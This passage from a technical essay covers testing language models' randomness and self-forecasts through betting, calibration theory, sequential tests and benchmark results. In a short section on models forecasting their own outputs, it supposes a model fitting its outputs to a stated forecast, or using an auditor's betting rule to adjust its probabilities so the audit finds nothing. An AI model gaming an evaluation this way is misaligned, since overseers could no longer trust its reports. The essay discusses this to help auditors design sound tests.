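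No such limit covers all computable strategies. For any record, some program contains the whole record as a list and would have won every bet. A mixture could include every program, but most would have such small shares that an evaluator could learn nothing about them from the final total. For example, every strategy on the evaluator's list would probably fail on a secure generator's flips, although some computable strategy could win on them.

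### Outputs that never appeared

Evaluators often care about an output that should almost never occur, such as a leaked password. If its true rate is r, the chance of never seeing it in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. That chance falls below 5 percent once r exceeds roughly (ln 20)/n, so the upper limit on the rate at 95 percent confidence is about 3/n. After 10,000 trials without the output, it could still occur three times in 10,000. At that rate, a service with a million requests a day would produce it 300 times daily. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million trials without the output.

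In betting terms, the evaluator tests the hypothesis that the rate is r by staking all their capital against the output on every trial. Each trial without the output multiplies their capital by 1/(1 − r), so it reaches 20 times its starting value after about 3/r trials. As long as the output hasn't appeared, the evaluator can check the limit as often as they like without weakening it. But a single appearance bankrupts them, so an evaluator who wants to continue after that has to keep some money in reserve from the start, which makes the limit from a clean record slightly weaker.

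The asymmetry between positive and negative results is especially large for very rare outputs, because one example can discredit a claim that an output is very rare, while supporting the claim takes millions of trials. If the baseline rate is one in a million and the evaluator forecasts one in a thousand, a single appearance multiplies the evaluator's capital by 1,000.

### Related prompts

The 3/n rule assumes independent trials. Suppose an evaluator writes 100 prompts, collects 100 replies to each, and never sees the bad output. If the model always gives the bad output on a few unusual prompts and never on others, the repeated replies add no information, and up to 3 percent of prompts could still produce it. The limit would be 0.03 percent only if the evaluator had drawn a new prompt for each of the 10,000 replies.

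Betting tests can tolerate some forms of dependence. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas, 2026) constructs confidence intervals that require only that the expected value of each observation, given all the earlier ones, stays the same, while the spread may change with the history. Replies to closely related prompts violate even this condition, because a failure on one paraphrase makes a failure on the next more likely. A simple solution is to treat each group of related prompts as one observation, scored by its average. This leaves fewer observations but makes the assumption more reasonable.

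Sometimes an evaluator only wants to know about a fixed bank of prompts. If the model always gives the same answer to a prompt, they can test the prompts in random order without repeating any. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas extend their method to this case by updating the odds after every draw. If the bank has N prompts and a hypothesised average score of m, and the first i − 1 scores add up to S, the fair price for the next score is

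(Nm − S)/(N − i + 1).

Each draw reduces the uncertainty about the rest. With 5,000 prompts drawn from a bank of 10,000, the margin of error for a rate near 50 percent is 1.0 percentage points instead of the usual 1.4. If none of the 5,000 produced a bad output, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that at most four prompts in the whole bank do, because the sample would miss all of five such prompts only about 3 percent of the time. An evaluator who tests the entire bank has no uncertainty left about it but still knows nothing about prompts outside it.

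### Models that change during the test

Providers can update a model in the middle of a test. Suppose a model's coin flips come up heads 60 percent of the time for 500 flips and are fair after that. An evaluator who starts with one unit and always stakes 20 percent of their capital on heads would typically reach about 23,000 units, then lose nearly all of it over the next 500 flips. The peak is still valid evidence against the hypothesis that the flips were fair throughout, but it isn't evidence that anyone can predict the current model.

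A change in the other direction can hide a pattern. If the first 500 flips are exactly half heads and the next 500 are 60 percent heads, the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator keeps giving weight to the old flips, and the evaluator finishes with only about 4 units. An evaluator who started afresh at the change would finish with 840. An evaluator who doesn't know when a change might happen can split their capital equally among ten accounts that start 100 flips apart. The account that starts at the change contributes about 84 units, easily enough to reject the baseline.

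Negative results also become harder to interpret. When the record changes over time, a test can at best put an upper limit on a strategy's average accuracy during the test. If a model was unpredictable for nine days and predictable on the tenth, the strategy's average accuracy might be low, but the tenth day would matter most to someone using the model now.

A bettor can win because the model changed or because the baseline was wrong all along. Ng and Ciletti try to separate these explanations by running several bettors at once against the forecasts of context-tree weighting. They argue that, once the forecaster has had time to learn, one simple kind of bettor can win only if the source has changed. If that bettor wins, their algorithm restarts the forecaster. If more flexible bettors win instead, it lets the forecaster use more past outputs. The diagnosis assumes that each output depends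 on a limited number of past outputs, which may not be true of a language model.

### Testing with a deadline

The freedom to stop at any time can reduce power, which is the probability of rejecting a false baseline. Suppose a model gives 60 percent heads and an evaluator can observe 158 flips. A conventional test that rejects a fair coin if there are at least 90 heads has a false-alarm rate just under 5 percent and a power of about 80 percent. An evaluator who knows the bias and bets 20 percent of their capital on heads at each flip has, by my approximation, only about a 65 percent chance of reaching 20 units within 158 flips, and needs about 220 flips for an 80 percent chance. Part of the reason is that the 5 percent limit from Ville's inequality covers false alarms over an unlimited number of flips. With a fair coin, this evaluator has only about a 3 percent chance of a false alarm in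 the first 158 flips, so the betting test doesn't use the full 5 percent in that time.

The gap grows when the evaluator has to estimate the size of the effect. In *Anytime Validity is Free*, Koning and van Meer (2025) consider 100 measurements with a true mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1, and test the hypothesis that the mean is zero. The conventional test has a power of 91 percent. A sequential test based on the likelihood ratio has a power of 79 percent if it uses the true mean and 47 percent if it estimates the mean as the data arrive. In *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, Holmes and Walker (2026) make a similar comparison and report a power of 90 percent for the conventional test and 44 percent for a standard sequential test. They write that existing sequential methods often need nearly twice the sample size to match a conventional test.

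Both papers conclude that the loss isn't inevitable, and I think they are right, at least when there is a fixed deadline. Koning and van Meer track the probability, given the data so far, that the conventional test will eventually reject if the hypothesis is true. The same method turned a test for pseudorandomness into a betting strategy. In the 158-flip example, the bettor keeps their capital proportional to the chance that a fair coin would bring the total to 90 heads. They end with about 21 units if the conventional test rejects and nothing if it doesn't, so the bet has exactly the same power as the test, and the bettor can stop as soon as the 90th head appears.

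Holmes and Walker stop earlier, when this probability passes a high threshold that they calibrate by simulation. Because stopping early adds chances of a false alarm, they make the final test slightly stricter. In their examples, raising the maximum sample size by about 2 percent restores the lost power, and the average sample size falls by around 25 percent when the hypothesis is false. Their method had 91 percent power in the comparison where the standard sequential test had 44 percent.

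It is better to compare ways of choosing stakes than to treat Holmes and Walker's approach as an alternative to betting, as they do. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) proves that, when the baseline and the alternative are both fully specified, betting one round at a time loses no power compared with any other test based on e-values. Kelly's stakes maximise long-run growth, which is not the goal of an evaluator with a deadline.

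Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas derive stakes for that goal. Let p be the bettor's capital as a fraction of the target and r the number of flips left. With the variance of a fair coin, their formula for the share to stake on each flip becomes

φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/(p√r),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a normal variable falls with probability p. A bettor with 1 unit, a target of 20 and 158 flips left stakes 16 percent. If they still have 1 unit with 50 flips left, they stake 29 percent, but if they have 10 units by then, they stake only 11 percent. Bettors who are behind take more risk because a small profit at the deadline is worth nothing to them. For independent data, the resulting confidence intervals approach the width of ordinary ones as the sample grows. *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (2026) likewise studies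 how the best stake depends on both the time left and the bettor's capital.

Such strategies are a poor choice if the evaluator might want to continue past the deadline. If the model gave only 55 percent heads, the 158-flip bettor would end up with nothing about two times in three, while a Kelly bettor would still have money to stake on later flips. Koning and van Meer propose switching to a new test before the deadline. If the chance of an eventual rejection is 30 percent at that point, the evaluator can replace the original test with a new one that has a false-alarm rate of 30 percent, and the whole procedure keeps its original rate of 5 percent.

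Stakes are harder to choose when the evaluator trains a predictor during the test, because the predictor's early results understate how good it has become. In *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing*, Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2026) therefore estimate the current predictor's likely winnings by repeatedly leaving out one past observation, retraining on the others and testing on the one left out. These estimates are noisy when there is little data, so the method also reduces the stakes when uncertainty is high. In experiments on detecting differences between two data sources and dependence between variables, it rejected false hypotheses more often than earlier betting strategies did. The method relies on independent data from an unchanging source. If a model changes during the test, the evaluator may stake too much on an outdated pattern, but the false-alarm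 guarantee still holds.

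## Can someone who knows nothing pass as a good forecaster?

Suppose an evaluator tests someone's claim that they can predict a model by comparing their forecasts with the model's outputs. A forecaster who knows nothing about the model can pass many natural tests of this kind by choosing forecasts at random in the right way. A test that requires winning money at fixed odds is harder to pass without knowledge of the model, but some true experts fail it.

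### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if the events to which they give a probability of p happen about a fraction p of the time. For example, about 70 percent of the flips for which they forecast a 70 percent chance of heads should be heads. In their survey *Calibration* (2011), Foster and Vohra measure departures from this with the score

C = Σ (nₚ/t)(ρₚ − p)²,

where t is the number of forecasts, nₚ is how many of them were equal to p, and ρₚ is the share of heads on those occasions. The forecaster is calibrated if C approaches zero as the record grows.

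A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. If a model's coin flips alternate strictly between heads and tails, a forecaster who always gives heads a 50 percent chance has a calibration error of zero in the long run. A forecaster who gives heads a 90 percent chance before every head and 10 percent before every tail has a larger error, 0.01, but their forecasts are far more useful. At even odds, betting on these forecasts makes capital grow by 0.85 doublings per flip, while betting on the constant 50 percent forecast earns nothing.

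An even weaker test compares only the average forecast with the overall share of heads. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a rule that passes it on every sequence. The forecaster starts at 50 percent, then forecasts heads with certainty whenever the average forecast so far is too low and tails with certainty whenever it is too high. This amounts to forecasting that the last flip will repeat. On alternating flips, every forecast after the first is wrong, and someone who bet everything on them would be bankrupt after the second flip. The rule still passes the test because the errors alternate between too high and too low, so after n flips the two averages differ by only 0.5/n.

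### Calibration by tossing coins

No fixed rule like this can be calibrated on every sequence. If the output is heads whenever the rule gives heads less than a 50 percent chance, and tails otherwise, the forecasts will be miscalibrated. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) credits this argument to Oakes. It resembles the way to construct a sequence on which a bettor loses.

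In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster can avoid this trap by drawing each forecast at random. An opponent, usually called Nature, chooses the outputs. Nature may know the forecaster's method and all past forecasts, but not the next random draw. Their method makes the forecaster calibrated in the long run, with probability one, whatever Nature does.

*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof, which Hart first presented in 1995, that a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing how the outcomes are generated. It treats forecasting as a game in which the forecaster wants a low calibration error and Nature wants a high one. If the forecaster knew Nature's strategy, including any probabilities it used, they could calculate the chance of heads before each flip and announce it, rounded to one of a fixed set of values. In a long game, the frequencies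 would then be close to the forecasts, so the forecaster has a good reply to each of Nature's strategies. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it doesn't matter who commits to a strategy first when both players have finitely many options, may randomise, and one gains what the other loses. The forecaster must therefore also have a single randomised strategy that does well against everything Nature could do.

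Hart notes how strange this looks, since every child has a mother but no woman is the mother of all children. His proof also shows that N³ outputs are enough for a calibration error of at most 1/N, so a thousand outputs are enough for an error of 0.1 and a million for 0.01. *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* (2024) uses the minimax theorem to get a faster rate for smooth calibration error, a more forgiving measure that treats nearby forecasts alike. The total error over T outputs need not grow faster than √T. *Calibeating* (2022) points out that minimax proofs show that a strategy exists without constructing it, but Foster and Vohra's original paper gave an explicit algorithm.

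### Harder tests

An evaluator can make a calibration test stricter by applying it separately to parts of the record. Suppose the outputs repeat the pattern tails, tails, heads, heads, and the forecaster always says 50 percent. The forecasts match the frequency of heads over the whole record, and also over the odd flips and the even flips separately. But they fail the test on the flips that come after two tails in a row, which are always heads.

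These checks resemble the selection rules that von Mises used to define random sequences. Foster and Vohra describe a theorem by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra showing that an ignorant forecaster can randomise to pass every check in any countable set in the long run, including the set of all checks a computer could carry out. The forecasts then fit past outputs, but they need not get any closer to the true probabilities of future ones.

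In 2003, Alvaro Sandroni proved a much more general result about tests that give a verdict after a fixed number of outputs. If a forecaster who states the true probabilities passes such a test with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever those probabilities are, then a forecaster who knows nothing has a randomised strategy that also passes with probability at least 1 − ε on every sequence of outputs.

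The proof again uses a minimax theorem. If the forecaster knew Nature's strategy, they could pass by stating its probabilities, because the test accepts the truth. Nature can't gain by choosing at random among several probability distributions, because the result is another distribution, which the forecaster could also state. So the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy Nature might use, and by the minimax theorem they have a single strategy that works against all of them.

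An evaluator gains little by keeping the test secret if they draw it at random and the forecaster knows the probabilities of the draw, because the forecaster can treat the whole procedure as one known test. Secrecy helps more when the forecaster has no idea which test to expect, since Olszewski and Sandroni prove that no randomised strategy can pass all such tests at once. They also extend Sandroni's theorem to tests that may reject at any time, as long as the tests use only the outputs and forecasts made so far.

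### Asking for the whole theory

A test can avoid the theorem's result by requiring more than one forecast at a time. The test in Olszewski and Sandroni's *A Nonmanipulable Test* (2009) requires a complete theory, meaning the probabilities the forecaster would state after every possible record, including records that never occur.

The evaluator first fixes a list of infinite sequences that includes a continuation of every finite record, such as all sequences with only finitely many heads. For each positive integer k, they then surround each listed sequence with a neighbourhood, the set of all sequences that agree with it up to some point. They choose that point late enough that the neighbourhood of the i-th sequence, excluding the sequence itself, has a probability of at most 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺ⁱ⁾ under the forecaster's theory. Excluding the listed sequences, all the neighbourhoods together then have a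 probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ. The test rejects the theory if the actual outputs are not a listed sequence but fall in one of these neighbourhoods for every k. If the theory is true, the probability of rejection is zero.

A forecaster who draws a theory at random can still be rejected. A small enough neighbourhood around each listed sequence lies inside the corresponding neighbourhoods for almost all the theories they might draw, so there are always some sequences on which they are certain to fail.

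This guarantee is weak in practice. Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that an ignorant forecaster is likely to fail. They note that, for any finite list of probability distributions, an ignorant forecaster can make rejection unlikely under all of them. A version of the test rejects after finitely many outputs, but that number can't be known in advance. If a contract pays for a theory but imposes a larger penalty when the test rejects it, the test could deter a forecaster who judges the contract by its worst case. A less pessimistic forecaster might still accept.

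If the forecaster is a program, it easily meets the requirement for a complete theory, because an evaluator with a copy can run it on any record.

### Limiting what the forecaster may claim

Sandroni's theorem also assumes that the evaluator must accept the true forecast, whatever it is. An evaluator who already knows something about the outputs can reject forecasts that contradict it. Suppose everyone agrees that a model's coin flips are independent with a fixed chance of heads, and the forecaster must name that chance in advance. Pomatto (2021) shows in *Testable forecasts* that the evaluator can test the claim against a benchmark that averages over all possible values of that chance. If the benchmark weights them equally, its probability of heads on the next flip is (heads so far + 1)/(flips so far + 2). The forecaster passes if they gave the whole record a higher probability than the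 benchmark did.

Over 1,000 flips of a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, a forecaster who named 60 percent would typically beat the benchmark by a factor of about 26, because the benchmark has to estimate the bias from the flips. A forecaster whose figure was off by more than about four percentage points would typically fail. Pomatto proves that similar tests work when each output may depend on the one before, and for the class of all processes in which distant outputs are almost independent.

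The test fails if the forecaster may also claim to be unsure of the bias, because they can then submit forecasts much like the benchmark's. Such claims belong to the class of exchangeable processes, in which the probability of a record doesn't depend on the order of its outputs. Bruno de Finetti proved that each of these processes is equivalent to tossing a coin whose bias was drawn at random beforehand. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) shows that an ignorant forecaster can still fool any finite test that true experts pass.

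With an infinite record, an evaluator can construct a test that no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing. The evaluator works out the exact bias from the outputs, and works out from the forecasts which distribution the forecaster thought the bias came from. The evaluator then compares the two using a version of the neighbourhood test. No finite record is enough, however precisely it determines the bias.

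This distinction may not matter to an evaluator who only wants good forecasts. Sandroni and Shmaya point out that someone who starts by giving every possible bias of the coin equal weight knows less than an expert at first, but eventually predicts the next flip almost as well.

### Limits on computing power

The strategies in these theorems may require enormous computation. Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, use this to design a test that is quick to run but extremely hard to fool. The evaluator reads the outputs as a number followed by a possible list of its prime factors, such as 15 followed by 5 and 3. The forecaster fails only if the factors are correct and the forecaster, having seen the number, gave them a probability below ε. Someone who knows the true probabilities fails with probability less than ε, because they fail only when an outcome occurs whose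 true probability was below ε.

To pass the test on every sequence, an ignorant forecaster would have to give the correct factors of every number a probability of at least ε. Anyone could then factor a number by showing it to the forecaster and sampling from its next forecasts. With ε = 0.05, this would take about 20 attempts on average. No known method factors large numbers quickly on ordinary computers, and much of cryptography depends on that. Fortnow and Vohra also give a test that is even harder to fool. To pass it on every sequence, an ignorant forecaster would have to be able to solve any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. They conclude that Sandroni's theorem has little relevance to testing practical forecasting programs.

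That conclusion depends on the outputs being hard to predict. Chung, Lui and Pass prove in *Can theories be tested?* (2013) that if Nature is an efficient program, an efficient but ignorant forecaster can pass every efficient test that accepts true experts. "Efficient" means running in polynomial time, as in the definition of pseudorandomness, so the forecaster might still be too slow in practice.

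The two results are compatible if an efficient Nature is one whose odds are quick to compute from the outputs so far. They seem to conflict because a program can easily choose two large primes and print their product followed by the primes. But someone who sees only the product can't quickly work out the primes, so this program isn't an efficient Nature in that sense.

On that reading, an ordinary language model is an efficient Nature because it computes next-token probabilities from the visible text, so Chung and colleagues' theorem would be the relevant one. A model that chose primes in hidden reasoning before printing their product would be more like the factoring example.

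Other ways around Sandroni's theorem give the evaluator more to compare. Whitmeyer and Zhang argue in *Redeeming Falsifiability?* (2023) that a test can separate experts from non-experts if experts can gather more information to refine what they know. According to Foster and Vohra's survey, an evaluator with two forecasters, one of whom knows the true probabilities, can identify the expert by comparing the probability each gave to the observed sequence of outcomes. If neither knows the true probabilities, both can still pass a test meant to find the one who does.

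### What winning bets say about the bettor

Suppose the evaluator instead requires a forecaster to turn one unit into 20 by a set deadline, betting at fixed baseline odds. An ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing, because Ville's inequality limits their chance to 5 percent if the baseline is right. Sandroni's theorem doesn't apply because this test fails some true experts. For example, someone who knows that a model's coin flips are fair and independent can't expect to profit at even odds, even though their forecasts are perfect.

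The evaluator has to require the forecaster to beat the benchmark by a substantial margin. Pomatto describes a test that a forecaster passes by giving the observed record a higher probability than a fixed benchmark does, however small the difference. Suppose the record is ten flips and the benchmark is a fair coin. An ignorant forecaster can pick one of the 1,024 possible records at random, declare it impossible and spread its probability evenly over the others. They fail only if that record occurs, and the chance of that is 1 in 1,024 whatever the model does. In betting terms, passing this way turns one unit into about 1.001.

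Scoring forecasts by log loss alone doesn't solve the problem either. Foster and Vohra consider a test that passes a forecaster whose log loss equals the entropy of the outputs, but the evaluator would need to know that entropy beforehand, and for an unfamiliar model they usually don't.

If the baseline is wrong, a bettor can win without understanding the model. The half-on-heads rule would have won a lot of money on GPT-4o's coin flips, even for someone who chose heads only because people usually say it first. Someone with no opinion could have split their starting money evenly between that rule and the same rule for tails, and made half as much. Their winnings would show that the fair-coin baseline was wrong, but not that they knew anything about GPT-4o.

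The evaluator can require more knowledge by setting the odds with the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator. A forecaster then can't win just by noticing that some outputs are more common than others, but might still win by noticing something as simple as a tendency to alternate.

Luck is also a problem when many people bet. If 1,000 people bet at correct odds, on average at most 50 of them will reach 20 units at some point. The evaluator can ask the winners to start again with one unit on new outputs. Each of them then has at most a 5 percent chance of reaching 20 units by luck.

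### Odds that respond to the bettor

So far, the bettor has faced odds that don't depend on their strategy. A forecaster who can see the bettor's strategy before setting the odds can prevent them from winning, even without knowing anything about the outputs. This method is called defensive forecasting.

In the setup of *Bayesian logistic betting strategy against probability forecasting* (2012), a forecaster who announces a probability p of heads must also trade tickets at price p, each of which pays one unit if the flip is heads. Let S(p) be the number of tickets the bettor would buy at that price, with a negative number meaning that they sell. The bettor's capital then changes by

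S(p) × (x − p),

where x is 1 for heads and 0 for tails.

*Defensive forecasting* assumes that S changes continuously with the price p and that the forecaster knows S before choosing p. If the bettor would buy at some prices and sell at others, they would do neither at some price in between, so the forecaster chooses that price. If the bettor would buy at every price, the forecaster sets p to 1, so no ticket can pay more than it cost. If the bettor would sell at every price, the forecaster sets p to 0. The bettor's capital therefore never rises, whatever the outputs are.

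Suppose a bettor thinks the chance of heads is 75 percent, so they buy below that price and sell above it. The forecaster copies that opinion by announcing 75 percent, so the forecast is only as good as the bettor's opinion.

A bettor who buys tickets at any price below 0.5 and sells at 0.5 or above will bet at every price, so the forecaster must choose at random between a price just below 0.5 and one just above. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) shows that the forecaster can attribute almost any gain by the bettor to a faulty random number generator. The forecaster effectively bets against the generator and makes about as much money as the bettor does.

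The method also works when there are many possible outputs, such as tokens, and when the bettor reveals their strategy only one round at a time, according to *Predictions as statements and decisions*. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017) proves that a single forecaster can prevent every bettor on a numbered list from making an infinite profit on a finite budget.

This helps to explain why ignorant forecasters can be calibrated. If heads come up 60 percent of the time when the forecast is 50 percent, a bettor can profit by backing heads whenever they hear that forecast. A forecaster who defends against all such bets will be calibrated, but may still be easy to beat in other ways. For example, if heads and tails strictly alternate, a forecaster who defends only against bets on an overall lean can keep announcing about 50 percent, while a bettor who looks at the last flip doubles their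 money almost every time.

### When a model forecasts its own outputs

A language model's token probabilities are forecasts of its own output. If the sampler uses them unchanged, they are correct by construction, so nobody can expect to profit by betting at those odds without information about the random draw. The model may still be unable to state its probabilities in words or predict whether an answer will be right.

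Stated forecasts are harder to interpret, because the model also produces the outputs. Suppose a model writes that half of its next ten flips will be heads, then writes the flips in the same reply. It can make the forecast come true by strictly alternating heads and tails, which makes the flips easy to predict. If the forecast and the flips come from separate calls, the model can't fit one to the other, and the forecast may fail badly, as GPT-4o's 70/30 forecast did.

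A model with access to an auditor's betting rule could in principle also use defensive forecasting, adjusting its stated probabilities until the rule places no bet. The auditor would win nothing, but this would not be evidence that the model can predict its own outputs.

An auditor can reduce both risks by collecting the forecasts before the outputs, in separate conversations, and keeping the betting rule private until the forecasts are in. The auditor can then bet according to the model's forecasts, at odds set by an outside program that has seen the same transcripts. If these bets make a lot of money, the model's forecasts contain information about its outputs that the program lacked or didn't use.

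## Do models that are asked for random outputs pass statistical tests?

Models asked for random outputs mostly fail statistical tests. In experiments on models released up to spring 2026, separate requests for a random number or choice usually produced the same few answers. Models do better when they write many random values in one reply, but they then tend to avoid repetition, which gives a bettor a different way to win. None of the experiments involved betting. They relied mainly on conventional statistical tests, each of which checks for patterns that a particular kind of bet could exploit.

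### What the tests look for

The chi-square test compares how often each output appears with how often it should appear:

χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count.

GPT-4o's 170 heads and 30 tails give a χ² of 98, while a fair coin exceeds 6.6 only 1 percent of the time. The corresponding bet backs the same side on every flip. Half of χ² is roughly the natural logarithm of what the best such bet, chosen with hindsight, would have earned. Here half of χ² is 49 and the exact logarithm is 54.

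The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is suited to numbers on a continuous scale. It compares the share of outputs at or below each value with the expected share, and takes the largest gap. If half of the numbers should be negative but 80 percent of a model's numbers are, the gap is at least 30 percentage points, and a bettor can profit by betting on "negative". With 200 numbers, a gap above 9.6 points is significant at the 5 percent level.

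Neither test considers order. If a model writes 010101… for 1,000 digits, its χ² is zero, the best possible score. A runs test catches this sequence by counting unbroken stretches of the same digit. A random sequence should have about 500, and this one has 1,000. A serial test, which counts short patterns, also catches it, because 00 and 11 should each make up about a quarter of all pairs but never occur. The sequence 00110011… passes the runs test and has the right number of each pair, but it never contains 000 or 111.

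| Test | 010101… | 00110011… | Corresponding bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square on single digits | passes | passes | The same digit every time |
| Runs | fails | passes | A change from the last digit, or a repeat of it |
| Serial, pairs | fails | passes | The digit that usually follows the last one |
| Serial, triples | fails | fails | The digit that usually follows the last two |
| Compression | fails | fails | The continuations that a compression program can store most briefly |

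The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a suite of 15 statistical tests for random number generators, known as SP 800-22. It includes tests for frequencies, runs, serial patterns, regular cycles and compressibility. A sequence usually fails a test if its p-value is below 1 percent, so even a perfect generator fails about one test in a hundred.

Another NIST standard, SP 800-90B, covers the physical sources of randomness used in cryptographic systems. It is closer to betting, because some of its methods predict each symbol from the earlier ones. One of them tracks many rules of the form "repeat the symbol from *d* places back" and uses whichever has been most accurate so far. It would soon predict both sequences in the table perfectly, with *d* = 2 and *d* = 4 respectively.

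The standard converts a predictor's accuracy *a*, with an allowance for sampling error, into a min-entropy estimate of −log₂ *a*. For a predictor that is right 75 percent of the time on binary digits, this is 0.42 bits per digit, compared with 1 bit for fair coin flips. A bettor who followed its guesses at even odds with Kelly's stake would gain 0.19 doublings per digit.

Passing all these tests rules out only the patterns they look for, so a linear congruential generator can pass BigCrush and still be easy to predict. Failing a test is more informative because it usually points to a bet that would have won.

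### One answer per call

The audit by Zhao and colleagues tested 15 distributions, using the chi-square test for three and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for the other twelve. The median pass rate was 7 percent for single replies and zero for separate calls. At a significance level of 1 percent, a perfect sampler would usually pass all 15 tests.

Meta's Llama 4 Scout had the only pass in separate calls, when it was asked to answer 1 with a probability of 70 percent. On the same request, six other models missed the correct share of 1s by 31 or 32 percentage points, about as much as if they had answered 1 every time. GPT-4o did best in single replies, with six passes. It passed on the three simplest distributions, on none of the four in the middle group, and on three of the eight hardest.

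Changing the temperature hardly helped. Zhao and colleagues tried four settings from 0.2 to 1.2 on GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 3. In separate calls, the only pass was by GPT-4o at 1.2. At that setting, GPT-4o's long replies became unreadable for three distributions.

Zhao and colleagues also conclude that asking for more numbers makes the results worse. This is plausible for a single reply, because a model can drift as its list gets longer. But separate calls to an unchanging model can't drift, and their expected distance from the target can only fall or stay level as calls accumulate. The slow rise in distance they saw across separate calls must come from chance or from changes in the service. The p-values for those calls fall only because a larger sample detects the same error more easily.

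*UNPREDICTABENCH* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) includes everyday scenarios, short Python programs and lists to shuffle among its 448 problems, because requests for randomness don't always name a textbook distribution. In one problem, an engineer inspects six components with different chances of failure, and the model has to give one possible number of failures. The model answers each problem in 100 separate calls. It passes if a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test comparing its answers with 10,000 true draws gives a p-value of at least 0.0001.

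Nemotron 3 Super, an NVIDIA model, passed most often, on 32.6 percent of the problems. GPT-4o passed on 23.9 percent, the newer GPT-5.4 on 15.2 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 4.7 percent. When Abaskohi and colleagues tested only two answers per problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed on 97.8 percent. Its individual answers were nearly always plausible, and the problem showed up only when it gave more of them.

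These scores are low even though the test is lenient. With 100 answers and such a strict threshold for rejection, a model passes if the largest gap stays below about 22 percentage points. A coin-flipping model that gave 70 heads and 30 tails would pass, but a bettor who knew its bias would turn one unit into about 3,700 over those 100 flips. For shuffled lists, the test uses only the first item, so a model could pass even if the order of the rest were always predictable. Even so, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed every shuffling problem.

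Abaskohi and colleagues also compared the samples from a small Llama model with the probabilities it assigned to each answer. The two matched closely, so the problem was in the model's probabilities, not in the random draw. The large score gaps that Jang, Kim and Lee found suggest the same cause.

*Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* comes closest to measuring a bettor's winnings. It gives seven models 200 questions, half of them with images, and asks them to choose at random among equivalent options without reasoning first. It collects 50 answers to each question in English and in Chinese. One of its scores is the relative entropy between a model's choices and a uniform distribution. This equals the rate at which a bettor's money would grow if the bettor knew the model's preferences on each question and the odds treated every option as equally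 likely. The paper reports the score in natural logarithms, and the table converts it to doublings of the bettor's money per answer.

| Model | Text, English | Text, Chinese | Images, English | Images, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.48 | 1.48 | 1.82 | 1.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| GPT 5.1 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 1.42 | 1.34 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
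| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.52 | 0.71 | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 1.08 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.51 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 1.50 |

With only 50 answers per question, even a truly random model would score about 0.04 on a question with four options, so sampling error explains little of this. At 1.48 doublings per answer, a bettor would typically multiply their money by 20 in three answers. The language of the prompt matters a lot for some models, but in no consistent direction. Switching to Chinese nearly tripled the growth rate on Kimi K2.5's text questions but greatly reduced it on Claude Sonnet 4.6's image questions.

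### What one set of answers is worth

Teachers who write multiple-choice tests try to spread the correct answers evenly over the four positions so that nobody can score well by guessing. In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, for 1,000 medical questions in separate calls and told it to spread the answers evenly. They reported frequencies and chi-square values, which we can convert into a bettor's winnings. Suppose the bettor knows the frequencies beforehand and divides their money among the positions accordingly. At uniform odds, a winning stake pays 4 for 1.

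| Position of correct answer | Share of questions | Bettor's money multiplies by |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.3% | 0.13 |
| B | 20.3% | 0.81 |
| C | 63.9% | 2.56 |
| D | 12.5% | 0.50 |

The growth rate is the average of the base-2 logarithms in the last column, weighted by how often each result occurs:

0.033 log₂ 0.13 + 0.203 log₂ 0.81 + 0.639 log₂ 2.56 + 0.125 log₂ 0.50 ≈ 0.58.

The bettor's money therefore grows by 0.58 doublings per question, and they typically reach 20 units after seven or eight questions.

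Other models overuse different positions. Zhao and colleagues ran the same task on six models and found that GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, put 54.6 percent of the correct answers at C and 4.5 percent at A. GPT-4o put them at B most often, 46.8 percent of the time.

All these figures assume the bettor bets before seeing the question. A doctor who read the question and the four options first would win nearly every time, even if the answers were spread evenly.

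### Disobeying a request is different from being predictable

Many of these experiments test whether a model follows a requested distribution. A model can follow the request perfectly and still be easy to predict, or ignore it and be unpredictable. Suppose an evaluator asks for a 1 with 90 percent probability and a 0 otherwise. The table gives the highest rate, in doublings per answer, at which a bettor who knows how the model behaves can grow their money.

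| The model's answers | Bets at 90 to 10 odds | Bets at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 90 percent ones | 0 | 0.53 |
| Independent, 50 percent ones | 0.74 | 0 |
| Always 1 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Nine 1s and then a 0, repeated | 0.47 | 1 |

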